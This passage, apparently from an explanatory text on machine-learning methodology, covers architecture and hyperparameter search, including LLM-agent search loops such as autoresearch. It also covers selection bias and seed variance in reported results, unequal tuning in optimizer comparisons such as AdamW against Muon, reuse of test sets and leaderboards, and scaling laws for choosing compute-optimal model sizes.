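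Researchers looked for ways to estimate a layout's performance with less compute than training each candidate separately. In weight sharing, they train one large network that contains every candidate layout as a part, and score each candidate with the weights it inherits. This cut the compute needed about a thousandfold. But a candidate's score with inherited weights may differ from its score after its own training, so weight sharing can rank the layouts in the wrong order.

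In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar tested how much sophisticated search strategies contributed. They drew architectures at random from the spaces that leading methods searched, and stopped poor runs early. On CIFAR-10 and a standard language dataset, this did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method that combined a controller with weight sharing. Random search with weight sharing did better still, and on the language dataset it matched or beat every published architecture search method.

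One likely reason is that people had carefully built the search spaces from components already known to work. When most layouts in a space are good, a sophisticated strategy can add little, and much of the credit belongs to the people who designed the space.

### Search by language-model agents

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a system whose search space has almost no boundary. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes how it works. A language-model agent receives a 630-line program that trains a small language model, and may rewrite any of it. The agent makes a change, trains the model for a fixed period of a few minutes, and keeps the change if the validation score improves. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, that model trained 11% faster.

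Some critics replied that this was AutoML, the established field of automated model design, under another name. Karpathy answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. The loop of proposing designs, training them and keeping the best is old. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) attributes the difference to the search space, which is fixed in advance in classical methods but which an agent can change during the search.

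In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of search on Karpathy's task. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training program, set a range for each, and compared nine methods. They gave every method 24 hours of training time on one GPU, at five minutes per trial, and repeated each search with three seeds. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. All methods started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991.

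| Method | What it may change | Best score (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Qwen 27B) | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
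| CMA-ES | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen 27B | any code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen 27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

The classical methods clearly did better inside the fixed space. The agent restricted to the 14 hyperparameters barely improved on its starting point because it kept proposing configurations close to ones it had already tried. Another method, which used a language model as the surrogate, ran out of memory in 48% of its trials even though its prompt listed the earlier failures. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that small and mid-sized language models lose track of the results of past trials, whereas TPE and CMA-ES record them numerically.

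Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model, leaves most of the search to CMA-ES. On 30% of trials, the language model receives CMA-ES's proposal, its current probability distribution and a list of earlier results, and can replace the proposal with its own configuration. In one trial that set a new record for its run, CMA-ES had proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and chose a type of attention that needs less memory. When Qwen made 80% of the proposals instead of 30%, the score worsened from 0.9763 to 0.9902, close to its starting value.

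Some of the rankings are uncertain. Ferreira and colleagues write that the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 still falls short of TPE, but the gap is 0.0002, and TPE's results vary by about ten times that much between seeds. Centaur, using the same language model, beats TPE by 0.0029, roughly twice the standard error of the difference. That is suggestive evidence, but it comes from only three seeds and one task.

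Language models help partly by supplying a sensible starting point. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) studied this on tabular data, such as spreadsheets. A language-model adviser had good settings within very few trials, but nearly all of that advantage came from the default configuration it began with. Its own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points in validation and no measurable gain on held-out data. Classical search from the same default caught up within a few trials and then overtook it. Every method in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison had the same starting point, which may be one reason the restricted agent did so poorly.

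Brunzema and colleagues gave their agent, Sara, a Bayesian optimizer as a tool. Sara can ask it for suggestions, narrow the search ranges, switch the acquisition function, or override the optimizer and choose a configuration itself. On mathematical test functions with no description attached, Sara did about as well as Ax, a standard Bayesian optimizer. Centaur and a method that used only the language model did much worse, at times worse than random sampling, so Centaur's success on Karpathy's task may not carry over to others. The researchers had to rename the variables and move each function's minimum, because otherwise the language models could solve some of the functions on the first attempt. When Sara was given a description of the task and tuned the hyperparameters of neural networks, it improved faster than Ax at first but ended with about the same results.

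Agents that are free to edit code often end up tuning ordinary hyperparameters. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that a team of agents improved Karpathy's program from 0.9948 to 0.9777, close to TPE's score. More than half of the gain came from halving the batch size, one of the 14 hyperparameters in Ferreira and colleagues' list. The company Prime Intellect ran about 10,000 experiments with agents on a contest to train a small language model quickly. It found that the agents were very good at sweeping hyperparameters and combining known methods, but struggled to produce new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

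In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen and colleagues set nine targets that favoured redesigning the network, such as the fewest parameters or the least memory, and required a score below 1.05 bits per byte. Each search could run up to 100 experiments. With Claude Opus 5 driving the agents, TPE came last of seven methods overall. On the first target, it shrank the network from 50.3 million parameters to 26.4 million, while the best agent reached 13.2 million. One design that agents found for this target stores a single block of layers and applies it eight times, with separately learned multipliers at each pass. A search over preset hyperparameters can reach that design only if someone has already included block sharing as an option.

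These results do not overturn the earlier comparison, because the targets, language models and starting conditions all differ. They also give little support to elaborate agent systems. A plain procedure that keeps one program and tries one change at a time came second with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. AutoScientists came first with Opus 5 but fifth of six with GPT-6 Astra. Every candidate trained with the same seed, so small differences between methods may be noise.

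In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects, letting them change anything, and then ran the resulting code from scratch for up to 12 hours. Of 290 attempts, 124 ended up worse than the original code. Of the 263 submissions that made any change, 141 adjusted only hyperparameters, training length or similar settings. The other 122 changed the learning procedure and scored higher on average, 0.226 against 0.126 on a scale where the original code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. But agents with more time to reason changed the learning procedure far more often, so better reasoning may explain part of the difference.

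All these searches depend on trials that take little compute. An engineer may be able to run only a handful of trials for a network that takes hundreds of GPU hours to train. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on recorded results of low-compute experiments so that it could propose settings for high-compute ones in one to five trials. They measured regret, the gap to the best known configuration as a share of the gap between best and worst. This training lowered the model's average regret from 0.247 to 0.035.

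### Guarantees about the search

The guarantee for random search covers only a configuration's rank, and a highly ranked configuration can still produce a poor network. Ferreira and colleagues' random search made an average of 568 draws per seed. By the formula above, a search of this size has a 99.7% chance of including a configuration from the best 1% of the space. Yet its best configurations improved on the starting score by only about 0.004 on average, compared with 0.014 for TPE. More than half of the space was useless because the network did not fit in memory, and configurations as good as TPE's evidently make up far less than 1% of the space.

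A design's rank within a search space also gives no information about designs outside that space. A search over the width of the digit reader's middle layer could find the best width with certainty and still miss a different layout that makes half as many mistakes. For an agent that rewrites code, even the statement about rank has no clear meaning, because nobody has defined the set of programs the agent draws from or the probability of drawing each one.

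Proving that a search comes within a certain distance of the best configuration in the space requires an assumption about how the loss varies between the points tested. Suppose each of $d$ hyperparameters runs from 0 to 1, and changing each by at most $h$ changes the loss by at most $Kh$. If an engineer divides each range into $m$ equal parts and tests the middle of every cell, every configuration is within $1/(2m)$ of a tested one in each hyperparameter. The best tested loss is then within $K/(2m)$ of the best possible. With $K=1$ and six hyperparameters, guaranteeing a loss within 0.05 of the best requires testing ten values of each hyperparameter, which takes a million training runs. Theorists have proved that Bayesian optimization also approaches the best configuration as trials accumulate, provided the loss is as smooth as the surrogate assumes.

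Real training can violate any such assumption. For the simple loss $\theta^2$, a learning rate of 1 separates the runs that converge from those that diverge. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped the corresponding boundary for small neural networks with one hidden layer. In a typical experiment, he gave the two layers separate learning rates, trained the network with each pair on a fine grid, and coloured each grid point by whether training converged. He then repeated this on smaller and smaller pieces of the boundary, and new detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude. This happened with different non-linear functions, with full and partial batches, and with other pairs of hyperparameters.

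He compares this to the Mandelbrot set, a fractal made by repeatedly applying $z^2+c$ and recording the values of $c$ for which the results stay bounded. Training also applies one update repeatedly, and the hyperparameters correspond to $c$.

No fixed $K$ exists near such a boundary. Training can succeed at one learning rate and fail at another that matches it to eight decimal places, and it can fail at a learning rate between two that succeed. A surrogate that fits a smooth curve to the finished trials will be wrong there, however many trials it has. The guarantee for random search still holds because it does not depend on smoothness.

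Sohl-Dickstein's result is a measurement on tiny networks, not a theorem about all networks. His maps consist mostly of large regions where every run converges or every run diverges, and an engineer using hyperparameters well inside the converging region would never notice the fractal boundary. But training is often fastest near that boundary, because larger steps make quicker progress as long as they remain stable. A search for faster training therefore tends to move towards the region where its predictions are least reliable.

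## What a winning trial does and does not show

Suppose an engineer gives the digit reader a new type of layer, tries 20 configurations, and finds that the best one classifies 98.2% of the validation images correctly. A single run of the old design reached 97.6%. She might conclude that this network will read about 98.2% of new digits correctly, that the new method beats the old one, or that the new layer caused the improvement.

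The claim about the network requires a score on data not used to choose it. The comparison also requires that both methods had a similar chance to find good settings, and that the gap between them is larger than random seeds alone would produce. To credit the layer, she also has to change only the layer, retune the other settings, and rule out other causes such as extra parameters. If fresh data confirm the 98.2%, her claim about the network is correct even if the old design would have reached 98.5% with a better learning rate.

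### How choosing the best score inflates it

A validation score is the network's true accuracy plus some luck, and the highest of many scores usually owes something to good luck. Statisticians call the resulting overstatement selection bias. Suppose all the configurations are equally good, and their scores vary independently around the true accuracy in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The best score will then be too high by the following amounts on average:

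| Configurations tried | Excess in standard deviations | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

With 20 configurations, luck could account for nearly all of the engineer's 0.6-point lead.

The bias is smaller when the configurations really differ, because a good one can then win on merit. If the luck has standard deviation $\sigma$, the true accuracies have standard deviation $\tau$, and $m_n$ is the number in the middle column, the winner's average excess is

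$$m_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\tau = 1$, the best of 20 looks only 0.16 points too good. Selection bias therefore matters most late in a search, when the remaining candidates are nearly equal.

Some of the luck in a winning trial comes from the validation images and some from the seed. If the engineer keeps the winning network, any real advantage from fortunate starting weights remains, but retraining the same configuration with another seed loses it.

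Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, measured the effect by retraining their best configurations with new seeds. They scored models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 60 is equivalent to guessing evenly among 60 words, so lower is better. The winning runs had validation perplexities about one standard deviation better than the average of their reruns. One search ran about 1,500 trials. If all its configurations had been equally good, the winning run would be expected to beat the average of its reruns by more than three standard deviations, so most of the configurations were evidently worse than the winner. Even with a fixed seed, rounding differences on a single GPU produced almost as much variation as changing the seed.

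Scoring the winning network once on the test set gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, and a theorem limits how far that estimate is likely to be from the true accuracy. To make a claim about the method that produced the network, a researcher needs to repeat the training with several seeds. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two methods at the usual 5% significance level takes roughly $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs of each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores across seeds. A difference as large as the standard deviation takes about 16 runs of each method, and one half as large takes about 64.

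Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, used to rely on few runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and hyperparameters, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed so much that a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016, which most readers would take as proof that the groups had used different methods. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some papers also reported only their best few runs.

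Results also depended on the code. With the same small network, three implementations of the same algorithm had average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task. A researcher who used the weakest implementation as a baseline could have claimed a large improvement without developing a new method.

### Unequal tuning

A method can also win because its inventor spent more effort tuning it. Suppose two methods are equally good, and for both, the accuracies of randomly chosen configurations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who tries 100 configurations of her own method and 5 of the baseline will find that hers leads by about 1.3 points on average. Scoring the best configuration of each on fresh data would confirm the lead, because her network really is better than the badly tuned baseline, but she would be wrong to attribute the lead to the method.

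Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting how the expected best score grows with the number of trials. A researcher who has finished a random search can estimate this without any further training. Let $\hat P(S\le s)$ be the share of finished trials that scored $s$ or lower, and $\hat P(S<s)$ the share that scored lower. The estimated best score among $n$ trials is

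$$\widehat{E}_n=\sum_s s\,\Big(\hat P(S\le s)^n-\hat P(S<s)^n\Big)$$

The first power is the probability that all $n$ trials score at most $s$. Subtracting the probability that all of them score below $s$ leaves the probability that the best is exactly $s$. For five trials with accuracies of 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80%, the formula gives 75%, the plain average, for one trial and 77.1% for the best of two.

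Dodge, Card and colleagues compared two models for sorting film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple classifier without hidden layers, had higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and a convolutional neural network had higher expected accuracy with more. A researcher could therefore honestly report either as the winner. Giving both models the same number of trials also doesn't give them the same computing budget, since the neural network took 39 seconds to train on a GPU and logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor.

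Dodge, Card and colleagues also estimated how many trials it would take to match scores in earlier papers. On one dataset, matching a paper's score for a simple baseline took about 2 trials, while matching its score for a new method took about 20. This suggests that the new method had received more tuning, although the estimates depend on the search spaces, which Dodge, Card and colleagues had to choose themselves. In a random sample of 50 papers from a leading 2018 conference on language processing, only 10% stated the number of trials.

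A comparison between methods given different numbers of tuning trials can still be informative if the method with fewer trials wins, because giving it more would not reverse the result. If the method with more trials wins, the extra tuning may be the reason. Trial counts also leave out what engineers may already have learned, over years of use, about which settings suit a familiar method.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula gives too low a value on average because it can count the same trial twice. Averaging the better score over every pair of different trials in the example gives 77.6% instead of 77.1%. In one simulation, the error put the wrong method ahead. They also found that 95% confidence intervals from the bootstrap, a common resampling method, contained the true value only about 70% of the time for the best of 20 trials.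 Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. An estimator that is consistently a little low can rank methods more reliably than one that is right on average but varies more.

In 2017, retuning overturned several published rankings of language models. Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM, a 1997 design that reads text word by word and carries a memory forward, with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and a layer that Zoph and Le had found by automated architecture search. They gave all three the same parameter budgets and tuned them with Bayesian optimization. With 24 million parameters, the LSTM had the best (lowest) test perplexity on a standard collection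 of news text, at 58.3, compared with 59.7 for the searched design and 62.2 for the recurrent highway network. Earlier papers had reported 62.4 for a searched design with more than twice as many parameters and 69.0 for an LSTM of similar size. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported that a well-tuned LSTM did better than more complex designs.

Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM, but thought it more likely that the inventors of the highway network had already tuned their design well. On a second collection of text, the design found by search fell further behind the LSTM, 69.8 against 65.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that the search may have fitted the design to the first collection, where it was chosen from thousands of candidates.

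### Finding the component responsible

Even a fair comparison between two methods doesn't identify which part of the winner made the difference. When Melis and colleagues removed variational dropout from a highway network with 10 million parameters, test perplexity rose from 63.5 to 71.7. When they used recurrent dropout instead, perplexity was 63.0. The network evidently needed some kind of dropout there, but not the variational kind in particular, which the removal test alone could not have shown. In a one-layer LSTM of the same size, removing variational dropout raised perplexity by only 1.6, so its contribution also depends on the rest of the network.

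An improvement can depend on the codebase, the task or the size of the model. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested published changes to the transformer in one shared setup and found that many brought no improvement. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with later proposals. It reports that the 2021 study covered more than 40 changes in a model of about 220 million parameters. The 2026 study tested 19 changes and a baseline in models of 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. The main score was average accuracy on 12 tasks. Three baseline runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

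Six of the changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. But if none of 19 changes had any effect, there would be a 62% chance that at least one passed a test with a 5% error rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the 5% by 19, a standard precaution called the Bonferroni correction. Two changes passed this stricter test: HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalization steps, and Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero. With 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed during training with all three seeds.

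The evidence for Softpick is weaker than it looks, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A test on three Softpick runs and three baseline runs gave a p-value of 0.0053, and multiplying by 19, the number of changes, raises it to 0.10. Some of the changes that missed the cutoff may still be useful. Seven promising ones completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But they shared a single baseline run, and if that run scored low by chance, all seven look better than they are.

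A similar loss did not guarantee similar accuracy either. Replacing the usual attention formula with a sigmoid function raised the validation loss by only 2.4% but cut average task accuracy by 16 points. A search that ranked configurations by loss would have rated this network only slightly worse than the original.

Zhao and colleagues gave every model the same learning rate, weight decay and schedule, so that none benefited from extra tuning. But those settings may suit the baseline better than a network with altered layers, so a change that failed under them might succeed with settings tuned for it.

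### The optimizer dispute

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and a better one could save a lot of computing. For years, most developers of language models have used AdamW, which updates each weight separately:

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\delta)\,\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v_t$ is a running average of the squared gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\delta$ is the weight decay, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Newer optimizers such as Muon treat each layer's weights as a matrix. Muon splits the averaged gradient into directions and strengths, $M=P\Sigma Q^\top$. It then discards the strengths $\Sigma$ and updates with $PQ^\top$, so all directions get an equally strong update, including those in which the gradient was weak.

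Inventors of new optimizers often claimed that theirs trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues suspected in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) that many of these inventors had compared their optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers used AdamW settings copied from the recipe for GPT-3. In a model of 100 million parameters, retuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers.

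Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. For each optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did so. They repeated this for three model sizes and several amounts of training data. For hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale, they fitted a formula to predict good settings at 1.2 billion parameters. A full sweep for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by at most another 0.003.

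Wen, Hall and colleagues defined the speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the number the rival optimizer needed. At 130 million parameters, the best rivals had a speed-up of about 1.4. At 1.2 billion, it was about 1.1, and the lower loss no longer brought better results on other tasks. Across ten tasks, AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%. The speed-up also leaves out the time per step. They put the extra computation for matrix-based optimizers at under 10% with good code, but an overhead near 10% would cancel nearly all of a 1.1 speed-up.

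Giving all the optimizers the same settings would have been unfair because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion. Some rankings changed near the end of training as the learning rate fell. The matrix-based optimizers use different formulas, but all of them sped up training by a factor of about 1.3 in models of up to 520 million parameters. This shared result is better evidence that the matrix treatment caused the speed-up than a single winning optimizer would be.

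Another benchmark from 2025 ranked two refinements of AdamW above Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues traced the disagreement mostly to batch size. The other team's most carefully tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per update, while their own used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, which favours optimizers that average out the noise. A claim that Muon beats AdamW is therefore incomplete without the batch size, model size and amount of data. In the survey *Navigating LLM Valley*, Ranganath (2026) finds that papers differ so much in scale and tuning effort that readers struggle to tell a better optimizer from a better-tuned one.

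In 2026, part of the same group reported a larger and more lasting gain. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, proposed Hyperball, a modification that works with Muon, AdamW and other optimizers. It replaces weight decay with a fixed size for each weight matrix:

$$W_{t+1}=R\cdot N\big(W_t-\eta R\,N(u_t)\big),\qquad N(X)=\frac{X}{\lVert X\rVert}$$

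Here $u_t$ is the update that the underlying optimizer proposes, $\lVert X\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $R$ is the size of the matrix at the start of training. In networks with normalization layers, multiplying a weight matrix by a constant often leaves the output almost unchanged, so only the matrix's direction matters. The same update turns a large matrix less than a small one. Hyperball directly sets how far the matrix turns at each step. Wen, Dang and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the gradients are pure noise. In that model, ordinary weight decay sets the turn indirectly by settling the matrix at a certain size, and the turn depends mainly on the product $\eta\delta$. Two real runs with the same product but different learning rates had nearly identical loss curves, as the model predicts.

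At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% faster, and its advantage grew with the length of training. The two results are compatible because the earlier study tested a different algorithm, ordinary Muon with weight decay, which again gained only about 10% in the new experiments. The trends are compatible too, because the earlier speed-up fell from 1.4 to 1.1 as the model grew, while Hyperball's advantage grew with more data at one model size. The earlier study had also found that matrix-based optimizers gained more with longer training in small models.

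It is less clear how much of the 20 to 30% comes from Hyperball itself. The paper's summary gives the figure relative to methods with weight decay, but the paper's main comparison measures speed against AdamW. If the 20 to 30% is relative to AdamW, Muon with Hyperball is about 9 to 18% faster than ordinary Muon. On a public benchmark that counts the steps needed to reach a set loss, tuned Muon and Muon with Hyperball both took 3,325 steps. AdamW took 5,625 without Hyperball and 4,875 with it, although the baseline was a single run. Wen, Dang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with Muon and Hyperball, and its loss was 0.04 lower than with AdamW. They chose the settings for both runs by hand, and the runs differed in both the optimizer and the treatment of weight size, so the gain cannot be credited to Hyperball alone.

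### Using one test set many times

Researchers read each other's test scores, build on the methods that did best, and test again on the same examples. Over the years, the whole field could select methods that happen to suit a particular test set, even if every team uses it only for a final score.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for about a decade. The team built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as possible, and ran existing classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the classifiers' ranking stayed largely the same.

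Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If repeated use of the test sets had caused the drop, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because researchers had developed them after seeing the most scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, a small distribution shift. The old scores were thus a good guide to which classifier was better, even though they overstated accuracy on newly collected photographs.

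Classifiers often make the same mistakes, which helps explain why their ranking can stay reliable after a test set has been reused many times. Suppose two classifiers each get 90% of 10,000 test images right. If their mistakes were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.42 points. If exactly one of them is right on only 2% of the images, the standard deviation is 0.14 points. When mistakes overlap this much, an unlucky choice of images lowers both scores and hardly affects the ranking.

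Rankings are less trustworthy when competitors can hide their failed attempts. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chat models, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. If all 27 were equally good, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average, while a competitor that entered a single model would get no such boost.

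The classifiers that Recht and colleagues retested were tested on the same images, and chance affected them in similar ways. Private testing, by contrast, favours whoever can enter the most versions, so it can change the ranking as well as the scores. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data. A company can use that data to train its models on the kinds of questions that voters ask, which can raise its ranking without a matching improvement on other tasks.

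## Predicting large training runs from small ones

Hugging Face could run many trials for SmolLM3 but only one main run, so it had to choose the network's size, the amount of data, the learning rate and the batch size without comparing candidates at full scale. Copying the settings that won at small scale is risky, because rankings and margins can change with size. For example, the best new optimizers' speed-up over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models grew.

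Engineers therefore train a series of small networks, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict the large run. The formula may be wrong outside the range of the fit even if it is nearly perfect inside it. Suppose that, with unlimited data, the loss of some family of networks is exactly $1.69 + 406/N^{0.34}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. An engineer trains networks of 100 million to 1 billion parameters and sees the loss fall from 2.46 to 2.04. A plain power law $aN^{-b}$ through those two end points stays within 1.5% of the true curve between them, but at 100 billion parameters it gives 1.41, while the true loss is 1.76. She can check her formula at that size only by training the network, whereas a theorem would cover 100 billion parameters as well as 1 billion, provided its assumptions held for both.

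### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable: many different words can follow "she opened the". The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink.

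The published values are $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. The team then trained Chinchilla, which has about 70 billion parameters, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16. Doubling the number of parameters would lower the loss by about 0.018, and doubling the data would lower it by about 0.029.

An engineer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. Training takes roughly $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, because each parameter accounts for about two operations per token when the network computes its output and four more when backpropagation computes the gradient. Replacing $D$ with $C/(6N)$ leaves a loss that depends on $N$ alone, and setting its derivative to zero gives

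$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, making the network 1% larger saves exactly as much loss as the accompanying 1% cut in data adds. Solving for $N$ gives the compute-optimal size:

$$N^* = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{p}, \qquad p=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The best amount of data grows as $C^{1-p}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, $p$ is one half, and the network and the data should grow at the same rate.

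Small errors in the constants can greatly change the recommended model size. The published values give $p = 0.45$, which implies about 33 billion parameters with some 90 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's budget. Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, because two other analyses of the runs had put $p$ close to 0.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their constants fit the recovered data better and give $p = 0.51$, which implies about 73 billion parameters with 18 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio Hoffmann's team had used. They also found the original margins of error implausibly narrow, since such precision would have required over 600,000 runs and Hoffmann's team had probably used fewer than 500.

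### Why two careful teams disagreed

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had estimated $p$ at about 0.73 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). With ten times the compute, that exponent implies a model 5.4 times larger, compared with 3.2 times larger for an exponent of 0.5. With a thousand times the compute, the factors are 155 and 32. Kaplan's law influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Chinchilla later outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

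Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement by starting from Kaplan's set-up and correcting it step by step. They used 16 network sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and more than 900 training runs. For each of a series of compute budgets, they plotted the loss against network size, took the lowest point as the best size, and then fitted a line through the best sizes on logarithmic axes. These are the results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

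| Set-up | Exponent $p$ | Growth in model size for 10 times the compute | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 | 6.8 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.71 | 5.1 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.60 | 4.0 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 3.7 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 3.1 | 14 to 16 |

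The first row should be compared with 0.88, Kaplan's exponent before a correction for batch size that brought it down to 0.73.

Kaplan's team left out the last layer, which computes a score for every possible next token, when measuring both a network's size and its computation. That layer accounts for about 10% of the computation in the larger networks and about 90% in the smallest. If two networks actually have 10 million and 1 billion parameters, removing those shares leaves 1 million and 900 million, so a hundredfold increase looks like a 900-fold one.

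Warmup is an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan's team used the same warmup for every network, about 1.6 billion tokens. For small networks, this was about as long as the best training run, or longer. These networks needed extra data to finish warmup, so at small compute budgets, the best choice appeared to be a smaller network trained on more tokens. Porian and colleagues instead gave each network as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

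The batch size was also too large for small networks. With 524,288 tokens per batch, the best small runs had only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size and learning rate for each network size, and adjusted how quickly old values decay in AdamW's average of squared gradients. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so the old values need to decay more slowly.

Hoffmann's team had offered another explanation, that Kaplan did not match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run. Matching it lowered the loss substantially but barely changed the exponent, which reaches 0.50 in the last row of the table without any decay. The flaws that changed the exponent were those that hurt small networks more than large ones. A flaw that raised every network's loss by the same proportion could have left the best size at each budget unchanged.

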